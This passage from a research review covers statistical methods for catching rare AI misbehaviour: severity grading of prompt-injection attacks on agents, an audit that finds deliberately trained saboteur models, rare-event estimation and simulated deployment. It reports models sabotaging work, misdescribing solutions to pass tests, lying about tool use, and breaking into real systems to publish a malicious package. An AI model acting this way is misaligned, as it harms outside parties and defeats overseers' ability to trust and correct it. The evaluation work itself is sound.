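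The three-judge average agreed with the psychologist better than any single judge did on advice safety and emotional complexity. On crisis handling, however, the OpenAI judge agreed with him better than the average did (0.71 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). These comparisons rely on one psychologist, who helped design the scale, and on only about 11 replies for crisis handling. Keeman and Keeman also have an interest in the result because they release their own judge model.

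### Grading severity instead of counting successes

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, however severe the harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety test more broadly, as a measure of both how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded severity for AI agents that handle email, calendars and files. Attackers hid instructions in the material the agents read, and a program graded the worst thing each agent did on a scale from 0 to 6. These are the results for GPT-4o mini over 50 episodes with no defence and 50 with a defence that marks untrusted text:

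| Level | Worst outcome | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | Irreversible, but affects only the user | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Affects another person or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | Gives someone new access or powers | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 |

With the defence, the number of episodes at severity level 5 or 6 rose from one to three, even though the benchmark's own success rate fell from 48% to 40%, which suggests that the defence helps. The mean severity also fell, from 2.76 to 2.50, so averaging the grades would have hidden the increase too. Testers can only see a change in the worst outcomes if they look at the individual grades.

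Four episodes are far too few to show that the defence made severe outcomes more likely. If it had no effect on them, chance would split the four at least this unevenly about 62% of the time. A second result depends less on small differences in counts. Another defence cut the success rate from 40% to 0%, but in one of 55 episodes the agent still sent something to an outside party. The benchmark recorded that episode as safe because it checked for only one specific action.

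Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade a sample of the episodes. The models' grades agreed closely with the program's overall, but all three models gave level 4 to every episode the program had placed at level 6. They recognised the worst single action but missed the escalation. A judge can be accurate on average but unreliable at the top of the scale, where the grades matter most.

### Finding three saboteurs among five models

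Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's own audit would expose a model working against the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. One learned from examples of blatant sabotage and two from examples of mostly subtler sabotage, but they didn't train any of the three to evade an audit. Two harmless models served as a comparison.

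The researchers ran the automated audit with its usual settings, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who normally reviews these audits before a model's release, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs without knowing how each had been trained.

| Models | Average scores for misbehaviour | Bowman's estimate that the model was a saboteur |
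|---|---|---|
| Blatant saboteur | Clearly raised | Over 97% |
| Two subtler saboteurs | Not clearly different from the harmless models | Over 97% |
| Two harmless models | Used for comparison | Under 50% |

The audit's automated summary also identified only the blatant saboteur. But the judge had almost always scored the individual transcripts correctly, including those in which the other two models sabotaged work or stated that they intended to. Bowman found those transcripts by reading the highest-scoring ones. Scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful, even though that category isn't specifically about sabotage.

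The averages hid the evidence of severe misbehaviour because all five models also misbehaved in minor, erratic ways. Suppose two models have 2,100 transcripts each, and 30% of each model's transcripts score 4 for minor faults while the rest score 1. If ten of one model's scores change from 1 to 10, its mean rises by only 0.04, which is about the standard error of the difference between the two means. Sorting the transcripts from highest to lowest score would put those ten at the top.

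Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. The experiment therefore shows that averages can fail when the harmless models' own behaviour is noisy, not that they usually fail. It also involved one human auditor and models that sometimes sabotaged openly. Reading the top transcripts would be less useful against a saboteur whose every action looked like an honest mistake.

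A low average score can also lead people to dismiss high-scoring transcripts as grading errors. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two environments. After skimming the flagged runs, peralice thought the graders had made mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. Peralice calls the findings tentative.

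### Why auditors still use means

A computer can average thousands of scores instantly, while a person needs hours to read even a small share of the transcripts. The mean also changes little when a judge makes a single mistake. If a judge wrongly gives one of 4,100 harmless transcripts a 10, the mean rises by 0.002, while the highest score jumps to the top of the scale. The highest score also tends to rise as auditors run more sessions, so it is a poor basis for comparing audits of different sizes.

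Means are good at showing trends. Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively to justify an action. A judge graded each model from 1 to 10 on 12 scenarios, run five times each. The mean was between about 4.5 and 5.9 for Anthropic's older models, but only 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also plotted the individual scores, and the plot shows that both newer models had a median of 1 and a few high outliers.

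Averages may be the best way to catch some forms of sabotage. If a model deliberately does slightly worse work for one group of users, no single transcript will prove it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors would have to compare average performance across many tasks, and say their automated auditor doesn't yet do this effectively.

### Mild before release, severe afterwards

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The company later disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.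 The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

In its September 2026 account, Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says that its system cards had described milder forms of both. For example, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. The pre-release audit did not show that the same tendencies could become this severe.

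One training decision shows how a small change in general scores can mislead. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks had a mean score of 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

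That later comparison also used means, so averaging can't have been the whole problem. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, so no summary of the original transcripts could have revealed behaviour in that situation.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise and run it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, the model it had resembled in the general assessment. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%, although on the general audit Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, ahead of Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the investigator was trying to provoke harm and the models were right when they concluded the situation was simulated. Anthropic also cautions against using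 the rates to rank its models precisely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also provides evidence from a real system. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access deliberately switched on, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Behaviour that is rare across all situations can be common in one of them. If four of the 4,100 sessions in a general audit had used Anthropic's new exercise, an 82% failure rate would have produced about three transcripts with severe harm. Even if the judge had given each of them a 10, the mean score would have risen by less than 0.01.

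## How can the rate of rare misbehaviour be estimated from small tests?

If a model has no failures in a test, its failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials, which can still mean thousands of failures a day for a widely used model. Researchers can estimate lower rates by sampling from a less safe copy of the model and correcting for the difference, or by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs in a test. They can also take large numbers of real conversations and replay them using a new model. Each estimate holds only for a particular set of inputs and can be no more accurate than the judge that decides what counts as a failure.

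### No failures in n trials

Suppose every trial is independent and fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to planning small medical trials, finds the upper limit $p_u$ by setting this chance to a chosen level. For 95% confidence, that level is 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

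If a model passes all 1,000 trials of a safety test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate uses the rule of three, which approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that never fails gets a limit of 3% from 100 trials and 0.03% from 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem with medicines, where regulators recommend the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. The result can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

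Sampling the same prompt repeatedly may add little information. Ten samples of each of 100 prompts count as 1,000 independent trials if every prompt has the same failure rate. If none of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. But if some prompts always fail and the rest never do, the extra samples add no information, and the limit is about 3% because there are effectively only 100 trials.

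The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

### How risk adds up over many queries

A deployed model receives many different queries, each with its own per-example rate $p_i$. If it answers each of $n$ queries once, the chance of at least one failure is

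$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx 1 - e^{-\sum_i p_i},$$

where the approximation holds if the rates are small. ASR@N uses the same kind of product, but for repeated attempts at one prompt.

Here are two made-up sets of a million queries, both with an average rate of about one in a million:

| Rates in the set | Chance of at least one failure | Without the ten riskiest queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million on every query | 63% | 63% |
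| 10% on ten queries, 1 in 100 million on the rest | 65% | 1% |

The first set has no especially risky queries. In the second set, ten queries account for nearly all of the risk. A developer who found them could almost eliminate that risk, but a random test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often harmful answers appear when nobody is using a special attack. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests and collected 10,000 answers to each from five open models, nearly 16 million answers in total. For comparison, they also collected one answer per request at temperature zero. A judge model scored every answer. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

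| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request also affected which model looked safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen with fewer samples, but to more requests once each had over 1,000 samples.

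Even this test leaves considerable uncertainty about individual requests. By the rule of three, a request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.03%.

The judge's false alarms also add up over 10,000 samples and could explain some of the increase. They must have been very rare on Olmo's answers, because the judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests. The judge could have raised more false alarms on the other models' answers, though, so the large figures for Llama and Qwen are less certain than they look.

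### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model, called the proposal, that produces harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts for less, to correct for the proposal's higher rate. With $k$ sampled answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

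where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the tested model and the proposal, and $h$ is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples. A tester who draws 500 samples directly from it will see no harmful answers about 95% of the time. Now suppose the proposal gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model. In 500 samples from the proposal, the tester will see about 50 harmful answers, each of which counts as 0.001. Their sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001.

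In practice, the weights vary. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful answer the tested model could produce, or the estimate will miss some. If the two models are too different, most of the proposal's harmful answers will be ones the tested model almost never gives, and the result will depend on a few answers with very large weights.

Angell and colleagues used steering vectors to create their proposal models. They kept each proposal close to the tested model by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the tested model finish an answer the proposal had started. They chose one combination of settings for each tested model, using a tenth of the requests. As with other uses of steering, the vector may not work on every request. Where it fails, the formula is still right on average, but a small sample will usually contain no harmful answers, so the estimate will be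 zero.

The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on small sets of leading but harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

This comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 direct samples. For Olmo, these were 82% of requests. The direct estimates are also rough at low rates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples.

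*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model because it samples only from the tested model. The method pauses partly written answers at intervals and uses more of the sampling budget on those that seem likely to end in the rare event.

It is hard to tell which partial answers are likely to lead to the behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the exact chance, after each word, that the finished answer will show the behaviour. But before the first word, that chance is the rate researchers are trying to estimate. Training a model to approximate it is also difficult, because a million ordinary runs would provide only about one example of a one-in-a-million behaviour.

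### Rewording and unseen requests

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the rate for another wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none meant to get around the tested models' safeguards. Many paraphrases changed the estimated rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's rate rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

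A tester who collects only one answer to each wording would often miss such changes. If a paraphrase raises the rate of misbehaviour from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the tester will almost certainly see two refusals.

Angell and colleagues then used these rates to predict the worst result on other requests. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have a rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a higher rate is

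$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted how often high rates would appear among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. This shows the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to predict than requests on new topics.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

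This formula can't predict rates higher than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for that at Anthropic. It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the per-example rate $p_i$ for each of $m$ test queries.
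2. Convert each rate to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Higher rates get higher scores, and the score has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a rate. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the $n$ queries.

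The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a rate of 1 in a million for the riskiest query in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. As powers of ten, these rates have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. It would be −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, which correspond to rates of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could thus foresee a fairly serious problem from a test in which no query produced the misbehaviour more than about once in 10,000 samples.

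Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They call this baseline log-normal because it gives $-\log p$ a log-normal distribution, whereas Biroli's model of repeated attacks gives $p$ itself a log-normal distribution.

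They forecast three quantities. This table gives the average error of each forecast in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a rate above a threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

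The forecast for the riskiest query, made from the line through the top ten, was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so it tends to overestimate. The log-normal baseline was too low 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

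Some of the forecasts outside the 72% success rate were very inaccurate. If that rate covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the rates being forecast were tiny, however, and the average error was under two percentage points.

The rates were tiny partly because most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, whereas a harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

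The forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten points, so it can change a lot with a different random set of test queries. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to a model, which would make the deployment queries riskier than the test queries.

### Replaying real conversations

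OpenAI's Deployment Simulation addresses this mismatch by using conversations that people have really had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
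3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a judge model check each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team tested this on GPT-5.4 with 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and retrospectively on three earlier models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts to make the simulation more realistic, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

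According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The errors for individual behaviours varied widely, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
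|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

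Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools worked. They checked this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates but often didn't. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the team's registered prediction that it would be more accurate on average was wrong. The simulation did better where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, beating the simple forecast on 8 of 11 behaviours. These cases matter most, but a developer can't tell in advance which behaviours will change that much.

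Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 large changes, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts got 7 right. GPT-5.2 was also less likely to classify the simulated conversations as tests because they were realistic. It classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional test items.

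### The floor of a simulation

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with a billion messages a day could have nearly 5,000 failures a day at a rate just below that. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that occurred at or above a threshold rate. With 700,000 conversations, that threshold was about 0.003%, or 20 expected examples. If one example had been enough and there were only one new kind to find, the rule of three would have put the threshold at about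 0.0004%.

Outside researchers can't usually see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With that many conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

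The average again hides poor results for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours related to tool use and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools, so they give a model few chances to misbehave in these ways.

Agents are also harder to simulate, because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to imitate the tools' responses.

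OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. A behaviour that never appeared in that many tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000. OpenAI later added a note that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

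### Climbing towards the rare event

In September 2026, a team at Pennsylvania State University published a method that needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If reaching severity level $L_m$ requires passing all the lower levels, then

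$$P(L_m) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_m \mid L_{m-1}).$$

The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe answers. It then generates variations of those prompts, accepts only those whose answers are at least as severe as the cut-off for that 10%, and again keeps the top 10%. It repeats this until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target severity.

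The team applied the method to answers that waste computing power by running on too long or repeating themselves. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, three rounds raised the cut-off from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About 33.5% of the last set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would have found only about one such answer.

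The probability holds only for the prompts that the method generates. A small language model supplies the vocabulary, and a random process picks 40 tokens from it, so the prompts look little like what people write. The safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to supply the vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.9% with another model's.

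Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". They are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With a single vocabulary, the probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. The team checked four estimates against direct sampling and found good agreement, but doesn't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

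### What each method requires

The methods differ in what has to be true for their estimates to apply to real use:

| Method | Inputs | Judge | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure limit | A random sample of the inputs the model will receive | Must not miss failures | Answers |
| Importance sampling | One fixed request at a time | Must grade single answers correctly | Internal weights |
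| Extreme-value forecast | Deployment queries like the test queries, with the same trend among the riskiest | An exact sentence or keyword in most tests so far | Word probabilities, or many answers per query |
| Deployment Simulation | Future conversations like recent ones | Must recognise 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in some cases from the model's reasoning | The unreleased model, and preferably private conversations |
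| Sequential sampling | Prompts from a stated random process | Must grade severity, not just pass or fail | Answers |

Some of the methods work better together. The extreme-value forecast needs accurate per-query rates, which importance sampling can supply from fewer samples. Williams and colleagues suggest that their simulation could measure lower rates if it included more of the riskier conversations and corrected for this afterwards, as importance sampling does.

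Checking a forecast against real use tests the choice of inputs much better than it tests the judge, because OpenAI applies the same judge before and after release. If the judge misses half of all cases, the predicted and observed rates will both be half the true value, and the forecast will still look accurate. A model that hides its misbehaviour from the judge could therefore get a low forecast that later monitoring appears to confirm.

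None of these methods can estimate the risk from a kind of situation missing from its inputs. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may never trigger failures that depend on a new model's abilities or tools. A developer has to think of such situations and build tests for them, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

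## When is the spread between examples real, and when is an average enough?

Measured results differ between examples partly because the examples truly differ and partly by chance. With few samples per example, chance alone can make a method that works equally well everywhere appear to work poorly on some examples and have the opposite effect on others. Testers can separate the two causes by repeating their measurements. Even when the spread is real, the average is the right figure for harms that add up, though not for cases where a single failure decides the outcome.

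### How chance imitates heterogeneity

Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of complying with each harmful request, and testers sample each request ten times. The observed rates will still have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10} \approx 0.16$. About one request in nine will have an observed rate of at most 20% or at least 80%. Among 100 requests, the chance that at least one has an observed rate of 90% or higher is roughly two in three. A tester will find apparent weak spots and could probably think of explanations for them, even though the differences are due to chance.

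Chance can also make an intervention appear to backfire. Suppose its true effect is +0.5 on every example, but each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of examples will then look reversed. Now suppose instead that there is no noise and the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Again, 31% look reversed, but this time they really are. Averaging several measurements of each example tells the two cases apart:

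| Measurements per example | Reversed if the spread is all noise | Reversed if the spread is all real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 31% |
| 16 | 2% | 31% |

The reversals in steering experiments don't come from this kind of sampling noise, because researchers read the model's logits directly.

Medical researchers have argued about the same problem for years. Doctors want to know which patients respond to a drug, but a trial doesn't show how a treated patient would have done without it, as Norbury and Seymour (2018) explain in *Response heterogeneity*. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates this with a simulated trial of 30 patients. Ranking only the patients on the drug makes some look like responders and others like non-responders, but outcomes in the placebo group vary too. According to *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food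 Clinical Trials*, considerable variation can appear even when a treatment has the same true effect on everyone.

Norbury and Seymour's most direct solution is to give each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once, but this is usually too slow and expensive. Language models are much easier to study this way because, as Wang points out, they can answer the same question repeatedly from a fresh start, while people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

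Chance can make a useless fix look effective too. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 5% failure rate, so about 50 fail in a first test. If developers change the model and retest only those 50, about 47 or 48 will pass even if the change did nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of examples selected for extreme results to be less extreme when retested. Developers can check for it by also retesting the unchanged model on the same prompts.

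### Subtracting the noise

One sample per example isn't enough to measure how much the true failure rates differ between examples. If the average failure rate is $m$, single pass-or-fail results have a variance of $m(1-m)$ however the true rates are spread. That is why the two models with 10% compliance rates at the start of this report looked the same until a second run.

With $K$ samples per example, testers can estimate the variance of the true rates $p_i$ from the observed rates $\hat p_i$:

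$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(p) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

The last term estimates the binomial variance, the spread that random sampling alone would produce. It divides by $K-1$ because dividing by $K$ tends to underestimate the noise when there are few samples.

Suppose the observed rates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.20, with ten samples per example. The observed variance is 0.04, and the average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Subtracting 0.21/9, or about 0.023, from the observed variance leaves 0.017 as the variance of the true rates, so their standard deviation is about 0.13. If the subtraction gives a negative number, researchers usually treat the true variance as zero.

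The subtraction is still necessary when you test more examples. Wang drew five samples per question from two models on a mathematics benchmark and estimated how much the difference between the models varied across questions. Without the subtraction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions, because the same bias affected every question.

To find out whether an intervention's effect varies between examples, testers can sample each example with and without it, take the difference in rates, and subtract the noise in both sets of samples from the spread of those differences. In Wang's comparisons of models, noise usually made up most of the spread. On the mathematics benchmark, real differences between questions typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in the gap between two models. For two training runs that started from the same coding model, real differences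 accounted for about 3%. These tests measured correct answers, so the proportions might differ for safety.

The method removes only variation between repeats. Larsen found that a judge gave inconsistent labels to identical responses for 9 of 154 prompts with one model and 1 of 643 with another. If testers judge every repeat separately, random errors like these count as noise. But if a judge always misreads the same kind of answer, the error will look like a true difference between examples.

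### Estimating one example's rate

The partial pooling formula for subgroups also works for single examples. The smaller the share of the observed variance that is real, the further the formula moves each observed rate towards the average. In the example with ten samples, that share is 0.017/0.04, or about 42%, so a request with an observed rate of 90% gets an estimate of 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.4, or about 67%.

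In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate version on small groups of questions. They moved each group's accuracy towards a prediction based on features such as its topic and the model's confidence. On average, this reduced the mean squared error by about 30% compared with the raw accuracies. It helped most in small groups, and on one benchmark where most groups were large, the raw accuracies were slightly better.

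Shrunken estimates are unsuitable for counting reversals because they vary less than the true effects do. Suppose the true effects have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that 16% of them are negative. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 33% of the raw measurements will be negative, but only about 1% of the shrunken estimates will be. Testers can get the right share by calculating it from the estimated distribution of true effects instead of counting the negative values in either list. Researchers who fit a Beta distribution to attack success rates use the same idea.

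### Do the same examples fail again?

A simpler check is to run the test twice and correlate the examples' scores from the two runs. If the spread is all noise, the correlation will be close to zero. In general, the correlation equals the share of the observed variance that is real, so two batches of ten samples would correlate at about 0.42 in the example above.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used this approach on 150 small language models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model failed to refuse. To estimate the noise, they correlated each model's odd-numbered samples with its even-numbered ones. If $r$ is the correlation between these halves, the reliability of the full set is

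$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

They then divided the correlation between two models by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$ to estimate what it would be without sampling noise. The corrected correlation was 0.984 for two models with the same pretraining but different safety training seeds, and 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds. Much of the spread between prompts is therefore real and carries over to other models, but some of it is specific to a single pretraining run.

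Choosing the worst prompts and measuring their rates on the same samples is a common mistake. A prompt can rank among the worst partly because of unlucky samples, so its observed rate is usually too high. Chang and colleagues instead picked the worst tenth using half of a model's samples and measured that model's rate on the other half. On these prompts, a model with the same pretraining had a rate 99.4% as high, while one with a different pretraining seed had a rate about 7% lower.

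Cutoffs make results look less repeatable. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliably vulnerable if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Only 75% of those prompts met the same standard on the model with identical pretraining, despite the correlation of 0.984. Many prompts were probably close to the 90% cutoff, where one or two samples can change the label.

The average failure rate was 53% according to the automatic judge, while a human audit suggested 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, they also found that models with the same pretraining agreed more closely.

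### Do lucky training runs stay lucky?

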